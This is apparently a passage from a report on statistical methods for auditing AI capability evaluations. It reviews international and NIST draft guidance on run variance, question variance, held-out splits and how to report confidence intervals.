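The International Network's members are government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guidance on 23 July 2026 as the network's first best practice document. The guidance covers automated capability tests, but not agents, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results.

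Within that scope, it supports much of the procedure. It recommends running each question several times, starting with small runs, using a power analysis to choose the number of questions, and checking AI judges against human grades on a representative sample. It also warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. An auditor should therefore measure the run variance at that setting rather than assume it is zero.

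Its only advice on uncertainty, in one sentence of the debugging section, is to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. The advice does not include stating whether the interval refers to the questions in the suite or to a wider population. An evaluator could follow it and still publish the pooled interval, which is wrong for both.

The document also suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning prompts and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, so that prompts aren't tuned on the questions used for the final score. For a suite of 200, that leaves 40 to 60 questions. With four runs each, the interval for generalized accuracy would be about ±11 points with 40 questions or ±9 with 60, instead of ±4.9 with all 200. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more.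 An auditor who replicates a score with the developer's prompts has nothing to tune and can use the whole suite.

The US guidance, NIST AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, and the International Network's July document still links to the draft. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment. That draft concerns a different kind of test, the uplift study, which measures how much a system improves what people can do.

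*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft AI 800-2 recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing a result beyond its intended scope. The comment from Princeton University shows that the draft also identifies two sources of error that add together, the sampling of a model's answers (run variance) and the hypothetical sampling of questions (question variance). Under the draft, evaluators should consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, which would give auditors the data they need for step 2.

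The draft also acknowledges that prompt format and the test environment can change a score in ways the statistical analysis does not cover. These effects belong in step 8 rather than in the standard error, as do contamination, cheating and kinds of questions that the suite lacks. For the suite of 200 questions, the auditor could report a score of 50%, ±2.8 points for these questions and ±4.9 points for others like them. A separate line could add that accuracy on all the intended tasks could be anywhere from 41% to 59% if a tenth of them are of a kind the suite does not contain.
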